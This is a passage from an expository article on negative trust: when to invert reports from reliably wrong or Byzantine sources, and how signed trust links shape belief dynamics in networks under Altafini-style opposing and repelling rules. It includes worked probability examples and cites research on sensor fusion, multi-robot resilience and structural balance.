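| Possible answers | Bits from a source that is always right | Bits from a source that is always wrong | Accuracy after ruling out its answer and guessing |
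|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 4 | 2 | 0.42 | 33% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 0.15 | 11% |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.01 | 1% |

A liar is as valuable as an honest expert only when there are two possible answers. With a hundred possible answers, the listener loses almost nothing by ignoring the liar.

The point at which trust should turn negative also depends on k, the number of possible answers. If a source is right with probability p and its errors fall evenly on the wrong answers, its weight becomes ln((k - 1) × p/(1 - p)), which is 0 when p = 1/k. *Cheaper and Better* (2015), on choosing crowd workers, likewise requires weights to be 0 for random guessers and negative only below that level. With four possible answers, a source that is right 40% of the time deserves positive trust even though it is usually wrong, because a random guesser would be right only 25% of the time.

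Even with several options, a source that is always wrong can be fully informative if its errors follow a pattern. Suppose it always names the next option on the list, saying B when the answer is A and C when it is B. A listener who knows the pattern can recover the answer every time. Raykar and Yu extend their score to several categories by using a table of how often an annotator gives each answer for each true category. The source in the example gets a perfect score of 1, while a source that picks at random among the wrong answers scores 1/9 when there are four options. A model that gives each source a single trust value cannot represent such a table, so it will treat both sources alike.

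### Knowing which way to turn

Inverting the reports of a source that is right 60% of the time makes the listener right 40% of the time, which is worse than tossing a coin. The listener therefore has to know whether the source is right more or less than half the time. It can usually estimate this from experience if it eventually finds out the answers, but estimating it is much harder if the listener sees only the reports.

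Bonald and Combes show how much a listener can learn from the reports alone. Each question scores +1 when two sources agree and -1 when they disagree. If the sources err independently, the average score is the product of their trust values. In the bridge example, it is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 for the two sources at 0.6, and 0.2 × (-0.8) = -0.16 for either of them paired with the liar. From the three averages, the listener can calculate the liar's squared trust value as (-0.16) × (-0.16) ÷ 0.04 = 0.64, so the value is either 0.8 or -0.8.

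We cannot tell from the reports alone whether a set of trust values is right or whether every sign should be reversed, because reversing them all leaves the product of any two values the same. For example, sources with accuracies of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 would agree and disagree with one another exactly as often as sources with accuracies of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1.

To decide which sources get negative trust, Bonald and Combes assume that the trust values add up to more than 0, meaning that the sources are, on average, right more often than wrong. In the bridge example the values add up to -0.4, so their method would give the liar a trust value of +0.8 and each of the better sources -0.2. A listener who used those values would be right 10% of the time. Bonald and Combes also prove that the number of questions needed to find the signs grows without limit as the sum approaches 0.

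The listener can avoid the problem if it has some evidence besides the reports. Raykar and Yu mention a common method: the buyer of the labels mixes in a few items whose labels are already known.

A similar difficulty arises when a listener knows that some of its sources lie but not which ones. Engineers who work on sensor networks call a sensor that may send false reports Byzantine. A fusion centre collects the reports from all the sensors and makes a decision. *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) proves that Byzantine sensors can make the reports useless to the fusion centre once they make up half of the network. If each sensor observes correctly with probability 0.9 and half of them flip what they see, a report from a randomly chosen sensor is right with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the fusion centre would do as well by guessing. If it knew which sensors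 were flipping their reports, it could invert those reports, and each sensor would then give the right answer with probability 0.9.

### Errors that change and errors that sources share

A trust value summarises past behaviour, so it is useful only if the source keeps behaving the same way. A sensor with its wires crossed will probably keep reversing its readings until someone repairs it. A listener who keeps inverting the readings after the repair will be wrong as often as it used to be right. Deliberate liars can also change their behaviour. *Capacity of Cooperative Fusion in the Presence of Byzantine Sensors* allows malicious sensors to act honestly at times to avoid detection by the fusion centre. A source with a reliability of 0.1 on half of the questions and 0.9 on the other half averages 0.5, and a listener who cannot tell the two kinds apart should give it a trust value of 0.

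The log-odds rule also needs independent errors. If two sources that are each right 10% of the time both say yes and err independently, the probability of no is 99%. If one copies the other, the probability is only 90%, and a listener who counts both reports is too confident. The same problem affects honest sources, and it is worse when sources relay what they heard from one another.

Shapley and Grofman show a stranger effect of shared errors with an example of three voters. On each question, one voter is certain to be wrong, perhaps because an opponent has deceived or bribed them, and nobody knows which one. The other two are each right with probability r, independently. If r is 0.9, each voter is right 60% of the time overall, because each has a one-in-three chance of being the one who is certain to be wrong.

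| Voters who are right | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1 | 18% |
| 2 | 81% |
| 3 | 0% |

The three voters are never all right at once, so a unanimous vote is always wrong. A listener who treated them as independent sources, each right 60% of the time, would put the probability that a unanimous vote is right at 77%. The best rule is to follow a two-to-one majority but reverse a unanimous vote. This rule is right 82% of the time, compared with 81% for always following the majority. The gain is tiny here, but no set of trust values could produce this rule, since each voter deserves positive trust and the listener should reverse their vote only when all three agree.

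### Sources that adapt

The argument for inversion is weakest when the source wants to mislead the listener and can work out how the listener treats its reports. If such a source knows the truth, it should lie to a listener who adopts its reports and tell the truth to one who inverts them.

Let x be the probability that the source tells the truth and y the probability that the listener inverts the report. The listener is right with probability

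x × (1 - y) + (1 - x) × y

If x is above 0.5, the listener can adopt every report and be right with probability x. If x is below 0.5, it can invert every report and be right with probability 1 - x. The source can keep the listener's accuracy to 0.5 only by telling the truth exactly half the time, and then the listener's choice makes no difference. The listener has to invert half the time or ignore the source and guess at random, since otherwise the source could exploit it. This is a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. At its equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing its behaviour, the reports carry no information and the right trust value is 0.

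*A Game-Theoretic Framework for Optimum Decision Fusion in the Presence of Byzantines* (Abrardo, Barni and colleagues, 2015) studies a richer version of this game. A fusion centre receives reports from many sensors about a sequence of yes-or-no states. Honest sensors report what they observe, and each Byzantine sensor flips its observation with some probability. If the sensors observe correctly with probability 0.9, a Byzantine sensor that always flips has a reliability of 0.1, and one that flips half the time has a reliability of 0.5. Abrardo and colleagues point out that ignoring suspects is not always the best policy. If the fusion centre knows which sensors always flip, it can cancel the attack by flipping their reports back.

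The attackers' best strategy depends on what the fusion centre can do with their reports. In earlier work that Abrardo and colleagues cite, the fusion centre reduced or removed the influence of suspects, and attackers did best by always flipping their reports. Abrardo and colleagues gave the fusion centre a rule that makes the best use of every report, including those from likely attackers. In some of their simulations, the attackers then did better by making their reports uninformative, especially when the fusion centre had enough data to identify them well. So a listener who is good at inverting false reports can cause a well-informed enemy to stop lying consistently, and inverting the enemy's reports then gives the listener no useful information.

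Not every self-interested source wants the listener to be wrong. A seller, for example, wants buyers to think a product is good whether or not it is. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, model a listener who thinks a report may come from an honest sender or from some other process. In one example, the other process is a strategic sender who gives the same favourable report whatever the truth.

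Suppose an honest seller says "good" about 90% of good products and 10% of bad ones, while a strategic seller says it about all products. A listener who starts with a 50% belief that a product is good, and thinks the two kinds of seller equally likely, should move to 63% on hearing "good", instead of the 90% that complete trust would justify. Even a listener almost sure that the seller is strategic should never fall below 50%, because the seller's bias is a reason to discount the praise but not to believe the opposite.

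In Noor and Yang's model, trust is the weight on the honest process, and it is always above 0 and at most 1. The listener may still become less confident in what a report claims if it thinks a dishonest sender would flip the truth. Suppose the strategic seller is replaced with one who says "good" about 10% of good products and 90% of bad ones, and the listener is 80% sure that it is dealing with that seller. On hearing "good", the listener should lower its probability that the product is good from 50% to 26%. Whether a distrustful listener should invert a report therefore depends on what it thinks an untrustworthy source does.

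### Why robots cut suspects off

Control engineers have a method for dealing with distrusted neighbours that does not use inversion. In their models, a team of robots has to agree on a shared quantity, such as a speed or a meeting point, by repeated averaging. Some of the robots may be malicious, and the others are not told which.

Yemini, Nedić and colleagues (2022), in *Resilient Distributed Optimization for Multi-Agent Cyberphysical Systems*, assume that every message comes with a separate observation of how trustworthy the sender is. The observation is a number from 0 to 1, where 0.5 carries no information. A robot might obtain it by checking whether a wireless signal arrives from the direction in which its sender claims to be. Single observations are unreliable, so the robots accumulate them. Ballotta, Vékássy and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Boosts Trust-Based Resilience in Cooperative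 Multi-Robot Systems*, use this rule:

total for a neighbour = the sum of (observation - 1/2) over all its messages so far

A robot trusts the neighbour while the total is 0 or more. It gives equal weights to itself and every neighbour it trusts, and a weight of 0 to the rest. For example, observations of 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.45 produce running totals of 0.1, 0, -0.2 and -0.25, so the robot stops trusting the neighbour after the third message. Because early totals are often wrong, Ballotta and colleagues also have each robot keep some weight on its own starting value and reduce that weight over time. If that weight falls slowly, the robots end up closer to the value they would have reached without any attackers, but they take longer to agree.

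The total can fall below 0, as a negative trust value would, but it measures whether the sender is legitimate, not whether its messages are the opposite of the truth. Yemini and colleagues prepare for the worst case instead of modelling what malicious agents send. In *Learning Trust Over Directed Graphs in Multiagent Systems* (Akgün, Gil and colleagues, 2022), malicious agents may also act arbitrarily, and legitimate agents stop accepting information from them once they have identified them. An observation of 0.1 means that the sender is probably malicious, but it doesn't show how to recover the truth from its messages.

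Inversion would also give an attacker a new way to steer the team. If a robot multiplied a suspect's value by -1, an attacker could pull the robot towards +10 by sending -10. These robots exchange quantities, so an attacker can choose almost any number, whereas reversing a yes-or-no report leaves only two possible results.

The robots gain little from inversion because they aim to reach the value they would have agreed on without the malicious robots, whose information plays no part in that value. Once a robot has correctly identified and cut off its malicious neighbours, it averages exactly as it should. Yemini and colleagues prove that their method finds the best solution even when most agents are malicious, provided that the legitimate ones remain connected to one another and the observations are right on average.

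Fung, Hailes and colleagues (2022), in *Trust-based Consensus in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Systems*, describe a case where inversion looks more attractive. Their agents must agree on 0 or 1, the right answer is always 1, and unreliable agents always send 0. The other agents learn whom to trust, but trust can only be 1 or 0, and an agent ignores any neighbour it distrusts. Inverting the unreliable agents' reports would reveal the right answer every time, but only because the right answer never changes. If it were 0 on half the questions, an agent that always sent 0 would be right half the time, and its reports would be useless. Ignoring such an agent works in both settings, and Fung and colleagues say their trust mechanism does not depend on how the unreliable agents fail.

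### Choosing between ignoring and inverting

Ignoring a source limits the harm it can do, because the listener's accuracy then depends only on its other sources. That makes ignoring a better policy than negative trust against an intelligent opponent, or when the listener knows only that something is wrong with a source. The listener also loses little by ignoring a source when it has other good ones or when the question has many possible answers.

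The case for inverting a source's claims is strongest when its errors have a cause unrelated to the listener, such as crossed wires or a form that someone has misread in the same way for years. The listener should check the source against known answers before inverting its claims, and keep checking in case the fault disappears. If the listener's other sources are weak, it could lose most of its information by ignoring the faulty one.

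A listener who is unsure whether a source is still reliably wrong can choose a trust value in between. Suppose the listener in the bridge example thinks there is a 62.5% chance that the third source is still at 0.1 and a 37.5% chance that someone has repaired it and it is now at 0.9. Its average reliability is then 0.625 × 0.1 + 0.375 × 0.9 = 0.4. Always doing the opposite of what it says would be right 60% of the time, which is no better than ignoring it. But a source at 0.4 has a weight of -0.41, equal in size to the weights of the two sources at 0.6. If the listener reverses the third source's vote, counts it equally with the other two and follows the majority, it will be right 64.8% of the time.

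## What fixed positive and negative trust does to a network

In a network, unlike in the examples so far, an agent's sources often listen to it too. When an agent inverts a neighbour, it changes its own belief, other agents react to the change, and some of those reactions affect its belief in turn. The simplest models fix every trust value at the start, so agents revise their beliefs but never their trust in one another.

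In an earlier example, an agent started at a probability of 0.5, with a trusted neighbour at 0.9 and a suspected liar at 0.1. It moved to 0.62 in a single round when it ignored the liar. On the scale from -1 to +1, the three starting beliefs are 0, 0.8 and -0.8. If the agent instead gives the liar a weight of -0.2, it moves further from the liar's belief, to 0.5 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.8 - 0.2 × (-0.8) = 0.4, a probability of 0.7.

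### Opposing and repelling

This agent started at exactly 0, which hides a choice. Researchers use two different rules for a negative link, and the rules agree only when the agent's own belief is 0. Shi, Altafini and Baras (2017), in *Dynamics over Signed Networks*, review the mathematics of both. If an agent with belief x distrusts a neighbour with belief y, and the link has strength b, the rules are:

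opposing rule: new x = (1 - b) × x - b × y

repelling rule: new x = (1 + b) × x - b × y

Under the opposing rule, the agent moves a fraction b of the way towards -y. Under the repelling rule, it moves away from y by a fraction b of its distance from y. The table shows how two agents who distrust each other move when b = 0.25.

| | First agent | Second agent | Sum | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
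| Start | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Opposing, round 1 | 0.55 | -0.05 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Opposing, round 2 | 0.425 | -0.175 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| Repelling, round 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Repelling, round 2 | 1.175 | -0.175 | 1 | 1.35 |

The opposing rule halves the sum each round and keeps the difference the same, so the agents converge to 0.3 and -0.3. The repelling rule keeps the sum the same and multiplies the difference by 1.5 each round. By the second round the first agent's belief is above 1, which has no meaning on a scale where 1 is certainty.

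The opposing rule depends on where zero lies. If we add 10 to both starting beliefs, the first agent moves from 10.8 to 5.55 under the opposing rule. Under the repelling rule it moves to 10.95, the same step of 0.15 as before. The opposing rule therefore makes sense only if 0 means no opinion either way, while the repelling rule suits quantities with no natural neutral point, such as a position on a political spectrum.

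Shi, Proutiere and colleagues (2013), in *The Evolution of Beliefs over Signed Social Networks*, give two interpretations of the opposing rule. Either the neighbour states its belief honestly and the listener moves towards the opposite, or the neighbour states the opposite of its belief and the listener trusts the statement. If both reversals happen, they cancel and the link behaves like a positive one. The repelling rule fits agents who want to stay close to friends and far from enemies, and who don't care what is true.

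Only the opposing rule follows the argument for inverting a reliably wrong source. Suppose an agent at 0.8 hears a belief of 0.2 from such a source. The source leans slightly towards yes, which is slight evidence for no, so the opposing rule lowers the agent's belief to 0.55. The repelling rule raises it to 0.95, because the source is less confident than the agent.

### Structural balance

The long-run result of either rule depends heavily on the pattern of positive and negative links. A network is structurally balanced if its agents split into two camps, with only positive links inside each camp and only negative links between them. *Structural balance in complex networks* (Vaccario, Górski and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the psychologist Fritz Heider, who suggested in 1946 that people form friendships with those who share their attitude to some third thing. Cartwright and Harary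 later restated it as a property of networks.

A network is balanced if and only if every loop of links contains an even number of negative ones. This is because each negative link in a balanced network crosses from one camp to the other, and a walk round a loop has to finish in the camp where it began. A triangle with two negative links is balanced, as in the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend, but a triangle with one or three is not. If every agent has a link to every other, checking the triangles is enough.

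Balance is not the same as harmony. Two camps whose members distrust everyone on the other side form a perfectly balanced network.

### Two camps, or everyone neutral

The control theorist Claudio Altafini introduced the opposing rule to models of opinion, and the network version now bears his name. Let every positive link have strength a and every negative link strength b. In each round, all agents update at once:

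new belief of i = belief of i + a × (sum, over trusted neighbours j, of belief of j - belief of i) - b × (sum, over distrusted neighbours j, of belief of j + belief of i)

Shi, Altafini and Baras prove what happens when links run both ways with the same sign, the network is connected and at least one link is negative. They also require a + b to be less than 1 divided by the largest number of neighbours that any agent has, which ensures that everyone keeps some weight on its own belief. If the network is balanced, the camps end at equal and opposite values:

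limit for camp 1 = (sum of starting beliefs in camp 1 - sum of starting beliefs in camp 2) ÷ number of agents

If the network is not balanced, every belief goes to 0.

The proof for balanced networks reverses the sign of every belief in camp 2 and leaves those in camp 1 unchanged. A negative link between agent i in camp 1 and agent j in camp 2 pulls i towards the negative of j's belief, which is j's new value, so in the new values i moves towards j. Likewise, j moves towards i. Links inside a camp work as before, since reversing two beliefs together doesn't change whether they are approaching each other. The new values therefore follow the ordinary averaging rule. Because the links are symmetric, these values all converge to their plain average. Undoing the change of sign puts camp 1 at that average and camp 2 at its negative.

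Three agents who start at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 illustrate both cases. In the balanced triangle, the first two trust each other and both have negative links with the third. In the unbalanced triangle, only the link between the first and third agents is negative. All links have a strength of 0.2.

| Round | Balanced triangle | Triangle with one negative link |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 | 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 |
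| 1 | 0.6, 0.48, -0.12 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.12 |
| 2 | 0.48, 0.43, -0.29 | 0.46, 0.50, 0.07 |
| 3 | 0.43, 0.41, -0.36 | 0.36, 0.41, 0.05 |
| 10 | 0.40, 0.40, -0.40 | 0.08, 0.09, 0.01 |
| Limit | 0.4, 0.4, -0.4 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the balanced triangle, the limit is (0.9 + 0.6 - 0.3) ÷ 3 = 0.4.

Doubling the network shows why beliefs in an unbalanced network go to 0. The construction appears in Proskurnikov and Tempo (2018), *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part II*. Each agent gets a mirror image that always holds the negative of its belief. A positive link between two agents joins them to each other, and also joins their mirror images. A negative link joins each agent to the other's mirror image. Every link in the doubled network is positive, so any agents who can reach one another come to agree. If the original network is balanced, the doubled network splits into two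 separate pieces, and no agent is in the same piece as its mirror image. If the original network is unbalanced, some loop with an odd number of negative links leads from an agent to its own mirror image. The two must come to agree, so the agent's belief goes to 0, the only value equal to its own negative.

The requirement that agents keep some weight on their own beliefs matters here. *Spreading and Structural Balance on Signed Networks* (Tian and Lambiotte, 2022) calls a network antibalanced if reversing every sign would make it balanced. The triangle with one negative link is an example. If its agents keep no weight on themselves and weight their two neighbours equally, their beliefs do not fade to 0. They end up alternating between 0.2, -0.2, 0.2 and -0.2, 0.2, -0.2 for ever, much as two agents who listen only to each other swap beliefs under the plain averaging rule.

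### What the opposing rule does to evidence

All three agents in the unbalanced triangle start out leaning towards yes, and one is almost sure. They end with no opinion, as they would from any other starting beliefs, so the evidence they began with is lost. Shi and colleagues (2013) describe starting beliefs on such a network as "entirely erased", and find this outcome hard to reconcile with what happens in real groups.

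In a balanced network, the links alone determine who ends up agreeing with whom. Starting beliefs determine only which side each camp takes and how firmly. The third agent in the balanced triangle started at 0.3 and finished at -0.4, although nobody gave it a reason to think the answer was no. If all three starting beliefs had had the opposite sign, the camps would have had the same members but swapped sides.

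Distrust between camps can erase an opinion that every agent shares. Suppose four agents form two camps of two, each camp distrusts the other, and all four agents start at 0.8. The limit is (0.8 + 0.8 - 0.8 - 0.8) ÷ 4 = 0. If the opinions were about whether a bridge is safe, all four agents would start out agreeing that it is and end up with no view.

A single link with the wrong sign is enough to pull beliefs to 0, but in a large network this may take a very long time. Suppose 100 agents form two camps, everyone has a link to everyone else, and each link has a strength of 0.004. If one link has the wrong sign, the camps are almost fully formed after about ten rounds, but the beliefs then take more than 4,000 rounds to fall halfway to 0. After a few hundred rounds, the two camps would still look stable.

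Real networks are seldom perfectly balanced. Vaccario and colleagues conclude that the evidence for balance is strongest in groups of three and weakest in whole networks. The theorem's division between two camps and everyone becoming neutral applies in the distant future, and before then a nearly balanced network can look polarised for a very long time.

### Distrust that runs one way

An agent may listen to another that never listens back, or distrust one that trusts it. Shi, Altafini and Baras extend the opposing-rule theorem to such one-way links, provided every agent's belief can reach every other agent, directly or through others. A balanced network still ends in two opposite camps, although some agents' starting beliefs now count for more than others'. In an unbalanced network, every belief still goes to 0.

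Liu, Chen and colleagues (2018) note in *Exponential Convergence of the Discrete-Time Altafini Model* that two agents with opposite attitudes to each other are enough to unbalance a network. This causes trouble in the case where negative trust seems most useful. Suppose a bridge is safe, and agents 1 and 2, with sound instruments, start at 0.8. Agent 3 has an instrument wired backwards and starts at -0.8. If distrust between agent 3 and the others is mutual, agents 1 and 2 correctly stay at 0.8, but agent 3 stays at -0.8 and never learns that the bridge is safe.

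It would be more sensible for agent 3 to trust the others while they invert it. But a loop from agent 1 to agent 3 and back then has one negative link, so the network is unbalanced. With all strengths at 0.2, the beliefs develop like this:

| Round | Agents 1 and 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | -0.8 |
| 1 | 0.8 | -0.16 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Limit | 0 | 0 |

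By round 2, agent 3 has learned from its neighbours that the bridge is probably safe. The neighbours still invert its belief, so that belief, though now correct, pushes them towards the wrong answer. The case for inversion depended on the source being wrong at a constant rate. That holds for agent 3's instrument but not for its belief, and the rule applies the trust value to the belief. The agents would avoid the problem if they exchanged instrument readings instead of beliefs, or if agents 1 and 2 stopped inverting agent 3 after its first report.

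If some agents' beliefs cannot reach the others, other outcomes are possible. In an example from Proskurnikov and Tempo, two agents distrust each other, and a third trusts both but has no influence on either. If the first two start at 0.8 and 0.2, they end at 0.3 and -0.3, as before. If the third puts three times as much weight on the first as on the second, it ends at 0.15, which is neither neutral nor in either camp, whatever it believed at the start.

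Liu and colleagues also let links come and go on a schedule that the beliefs do not affect. The outcome then depends on the network formed by combining all the links over each stretch of time. For example, two agents might trust each other in odd rounds and distrust each other in even rounds. The network is balanced in every round, but over any two consecutive rounds the pair has links of both signs. Trust shrinks the difference between their beliefs and distrust shrinks the sum, so both beliefs go to 0.

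### How much repulsion a group can absorb

Under the repelling rule, whether the positive links are strong enough to hold the group together matters more than whether the network is balanced. Shi, Altafini and Baras consider networks with two-way links in which the positive links alone connect everyone, and in which a is less than 1 divided by the largest number of trusted neighbours any agent has. They prove that b has a critical value below which all the agents converge to the plain average of their starting beliefs, and above which beliefs grow without limit from almost any starting point. The exceptions include starting points where all the agents hold the same belief, because there is no gap to widen.

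The critical value is easy to work out for three agents. Agents 1 and 2 trust each other with strength a, and so do agents 2 and 3, but agents 1 and 3 repel each other with strength b. Let d be the difference between the beliefs of agents 1 and 3. In each round, agent 2 pulls both of them towards itself, which reduces d by a × d. The negative link pushes each of them away from the other by b × d, which increases d by 2b × d. Therefore:

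new d = (1 - a + 2b) × d

The difference shrinks if b is less than a/2 and grows if b is more than a/2. Suppose a is 0.2, so the critical value of b is 0.1, and the agents start at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. If b is 0.05, they all converge to 0.6. If b is exactly 0.1, their beliefs never change. If b is 0.15, the difference grows by 10% a round. Agent 1's belief passes 1, which represents certainty, in round 4 and is about 36 after 50 rounds.

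Two agents joined by a negative link are held together better when the paths of positive links between them are shorter or more numerous. Thota, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Collective Decision-Making in Signed Networks*, measure this by treating each positive link as a wire that conducts with strength a. When the network has a single negative link, its critical strength equals how well these wires conduct between its two ends. In the triangle, current has to pass through two wires in a row, which conduct half as well as one, so the critical strength is a/2. In a ring of ten agents with one negative link, there are nine wires in a row, which give a/9. In a group of ten where everyone trusts everyone except for one hostile pair, there are eight paths of two wires each, which give 8 × a/2 = 4a, so this group can withstand a negative link that would split the ring.

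The 2013 paper by Shi and colleagues gives a threshold for large groups in which every agent is linked to every other, each link is negative with the same probability, and pairs meet at random. Beliefs converge on average if the share of negative links is below a/(a + b), where a is the strength of positive links and b the strength of negative ones, and diverge if it is above. When the two strengths are equal, beliefs converge on average as long as less than half of the links are negative.

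If the positive links do not connect everyone, any negative link, however weak, makes beliefs grow without limit. This happens in a network of two camps with positive links within each camp and only negative links between them, although beliefs in the same network settle under the opposing rule.

Below the threshold, the negative link slows agreement but doesn't change the final belief. In the example with b = 0.05, the three agents end at 0.6, the plain average of their starting beliefs of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, as they would if nobody distrusted anybody. Even if the third agent is a habitual liar, its starting belief counts for a third of the result. Repulsion either makes no lasting difference or drives beliefs off the scale, and in both cases the group fails to extract the information in a wrong report.

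### Chance meetings

In the models so far, all agents update at the same time. In the 2013 paper by Shi and colleagues, one randomly chosen pair of neighbours meets at a time, and only those two update. Shi, Altafini and Baras show that, with this change, beliefs under the opposing rule still reach the same limits with probability 1 if a and b are both between 0 and 1. If b is much larger, an agent overshoots the opposite of its neighbour's belief, and beliefs can grow without limit under the opposing rule too.

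When meetings are random and the positive links connect everyone, the repelling rule makes the largest gap between any two agents vanish, grow without limit, or swing forever between almost nothing and ever larger values. If the group as a whole diverges, the gap between any two agents, even two who trust each other, eventually exceeds any given size, although it may shrink again afterwards.

In some networks, repulsion cannot prevent agreement. Suppose trusting agents who meet adopt the midpoint of their beliefs (a = 1/2), and four agents have positive links that form a square. If the pairs on two opposite sides meet, and then the pairs on the other two sides, all four hold exactly the same belief. Repulsion then has no effect, however strong it is, because no difference in belief remains for it to widen. Random meetings are certain to produce this sequence eventually.

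The same works for eight agents at the corners of a cube, and for higher powers of two. But if a differs even slightly from 1/2, a single strong enough negative link can make beliefs diverge.

### Beliefs with a ceiling

Beliefs can be kept from running away by capping them. Shi and colleagues' 2013 paper adds an upper and a lower limit to the repelling rule, and a belief that an update would push past a limit stops there. The paper also allows meetings in which only one of the two agents updates. On a balanced network whose camps are each held together by positive links, one camp ends at the upper limit and the other at the lower, from almost any starting beliefs. The proof needs b to be large, but in simulations with limits of -1 and 1 and b = 0.2, the camps reached opposite limits in about 300 meetings.

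Capping keeps beliefs from reaching values such as 36, but they end up at certainty instead. Without seeing any new evidence, two agents in the balanced triangle that started at 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 become sure that the answer is yes and the third becomes sure that it is no, so one side must be completely wrong.

Some networks split into more than two groups that all distrust one another, an arrangement called weak balance. Under the opposing rule, the beliefs in such a network go to 0, because a triangle of three mutual enemies is unbalanced. Under the capped repelling rule, if every agent has a link to every other and b is large enough, each group's beliefs go to one of the limits. Since there are only two limits, at least two groups that distrust each other end up with the same extreme belief.

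If positive links connect the whole network, a small b still allows agreement. With a large enough b, every agent's belief keeps returning to both limits forever. Shi and colleagues simulated one such network, which reached agreement with b = 0.2. When they raised b to 7, an agent's belief swung between -1 and 1 for 5,000 meetings. At b = 7, an agent moves away from an enemy by seven times the gap between their beliefs, so this outcome is unlikely to describe any real group.

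### Outside pressure, forgetting and a mediator

The physicist Akira Ishii and his colleague Yasuko Kawahata wanted a model of arguments on social media in which distrust could drive people apart. In their model, by Ishii and Kawahata (2018), in *Opinion Dynamics Theory for Analysis of Consensus Formation and Division of Opinion*, each agent's belief changes at this rate:

rate of change = (sum, over other agents j, of D(i, j) × belief of j) + c(i) × outside pressure - f × own belief

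D(i, j) is agent i's trust in agent j, which can be positive or negative and need not match j's trust in i. Outside pressure stands for the mass media or the government, and c(i) is agent i's response to it, which can also be negative. The last term represents forgetting, at a rate f. Beliefs have no upper limit, though Ishii and Kawahata offer a formula that maps them to the range from -1 to +1.

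Distrust works roughly as it does under the opposing rule, since an agent moves towards the negative of its neighbour's belief, but here the agent doesn't stop when it gets there. Two agents who distrust each other at -1 and start at 0.5 and -0.5 reach about 3.7 and -3.7 after two units of time, if there is no outside pressure or forgetting. Trust amplifies beliefs in the same way. Two agents who trust each other and both lean towards yes become more and more extreme, whereas under the averaging rule they would meet in the middle.

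Forgetting can stop this growth only by erasing beliefs. The distrustful pair's beliefs grow without limit if f is below 1 and fade to 0 if f is above 1.

Ishii and Kawahata then add a mediator. Agents A and B start at 0.5 and -0.5 and distrust each other at -1. Agent C starts at 0.1. If A and B trust C only slightly, at 0.1, they move apart much as before. If they trust C at 1.5, and C trusts them both at 1, they both end up on the positive side with C. If C had started slightly below zero, both would have ended up negative. Ishii and Kawahata describe this as C bringing A and B together, and compare C to Nelson Mandela.

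The equations support a weaker conclusion. C pulls A and B equally, so the gap between them changes exactly as it would without C. If nothing is forgotten, the gap grows about 2.7-fold per unit of time. A and B end up on the same side because their average grows faster, about 3.7-fold per unit of time. The mediator gets two opposed extremists to agree on the direction, but they remain extreme and are further apart than before. On a scale from -1 to +1, both would count as certain.

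A revised model in *Consensus formation Online using Sociophysics method* (Kawahata and Ishii, 2019) replaces the neighbour's belief with the difference between the two agents' beliefs, so distrust pushes their beliefs apart. Influence also fades once the beliefs are further apart than a set distance. Agents who distrust each other therefore end up with almost no influence on each other, and their runaway divergence becomes very slow. Kawahata and Ishii compared the model with the tone of comments on two popular CNN videos. The simulated opinions formed clusters while the measured distribution was flat, and they concluded that the model needed more work. The comparison is a weak test because it includes no information about who trusted whom.

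### Remembering the starting belief

The 2026 model by Thota and colleagues deals more directly with erased and runaway beliefs. Each agent belongs to one of two groups that the modeller specifies in advance, such as political parties, and positive and negative links can occur anywhere, within groups or between them. Each agent also has a second quantity besides its belief, which Thota and colleagues call social effort. It builds up in response to disagreement with the agent's neighbours, gradually leaks away, and pushes the belief back against the influence of the network. The time constant τ (tau) sets how slowly the effort responds. Throughout the process, the following holds for every agent:

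belief + τ × effort = starting belief

As a result, the agents' final beliefs always depend partly on their starting ones. Suppose the distrustful pair at 0.8 and 0.2 are in different groups, and their link has a strength of 1. If τ is very large, the effort has little effect, and they end at 0.3 and -0.3, as they did under the opposing rule. If τ is 1, they end at 0.47 and -0.13. If τ is 0.1, they end at 0.72 and 0.12, so the second agent still leans towards yes. Anyone who knew the links and τ could work out the starting beliefs from the final ones, which is impossible once everyone is at 0.

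The effort prevents runaway growth only if it responds fast enough. On networks with strong antagonism, beliefs may still diverge if τ exceeds a maximum value.

Thota and colleagues sort networks by the net influence on each agent, which is the sum of its positive and negative links. If the net influence from both groups is positive or zero for everyone, the agents can reach consensus. If it is negative from the other group and positive or zero from the agent's own, the two groups can polarise. Both outcomes also depend on an electrical-resistance test, like the one for a single hostile pair, and on τ being very large. Otherwise the beliefs typically form several clusters. In one small example, strengthening a single negative link from 1 to 4 turned consensus into clusters.

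The researchers tried the model on two networks from American politics. The first connects nine Supreme Court justices by how often they voted together in 2006–2007. The simulated justices polarised when the positive links between the two blocs were weak, and formed clusters when those links were strong. The second connects senators in the 2015–2017 Congress by how often they sponsored the same bills. Only 18 of its 2,113 links between the parties were positive. To produce consensus, the researchers had to make 79 negative links positive and make every positive link 60 times as strong as a negative one.

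The signs of the links in these networks come from real behaviour, but the researchers chose the strengths, so the simulations do not show that justices or senators form their views this way. In the runs that ended in consensus or polarisation, τ was ten billion, so the effort had almost no effect. It matters in the clustered cases, where τ was 0.1 and the older rules would have led to neutrality or runaway beliefs. There, agents can distrust one another without losing their starting evidence, but only because each is continually drawn back to its initial belief.

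## Trust and distrust along a chain of agents

An agent has trust values only for its neighbours, but much of what they tell it comes from agents further away. To weigh a message that has passed through several agents, or to judge a stranger whom a neighbour knows, it has to combine the trust values along the chain. The obvious method, multiplying them, works for some yes-or-no reports but is much worse for deciding whom to trust.

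### Passing on a report

Suppose a yes-or-no report passes through two relays, agents that repeat what they hear. The first repeats it correctly with probability p1 and the second with probability p2, and otherwise they reverse it. If their errors are independent, the report arrives intact when both repeat it correctly or both reverse it:

reliability of the chain = p1 × p2 + (1 - p1) × (1 - p2)

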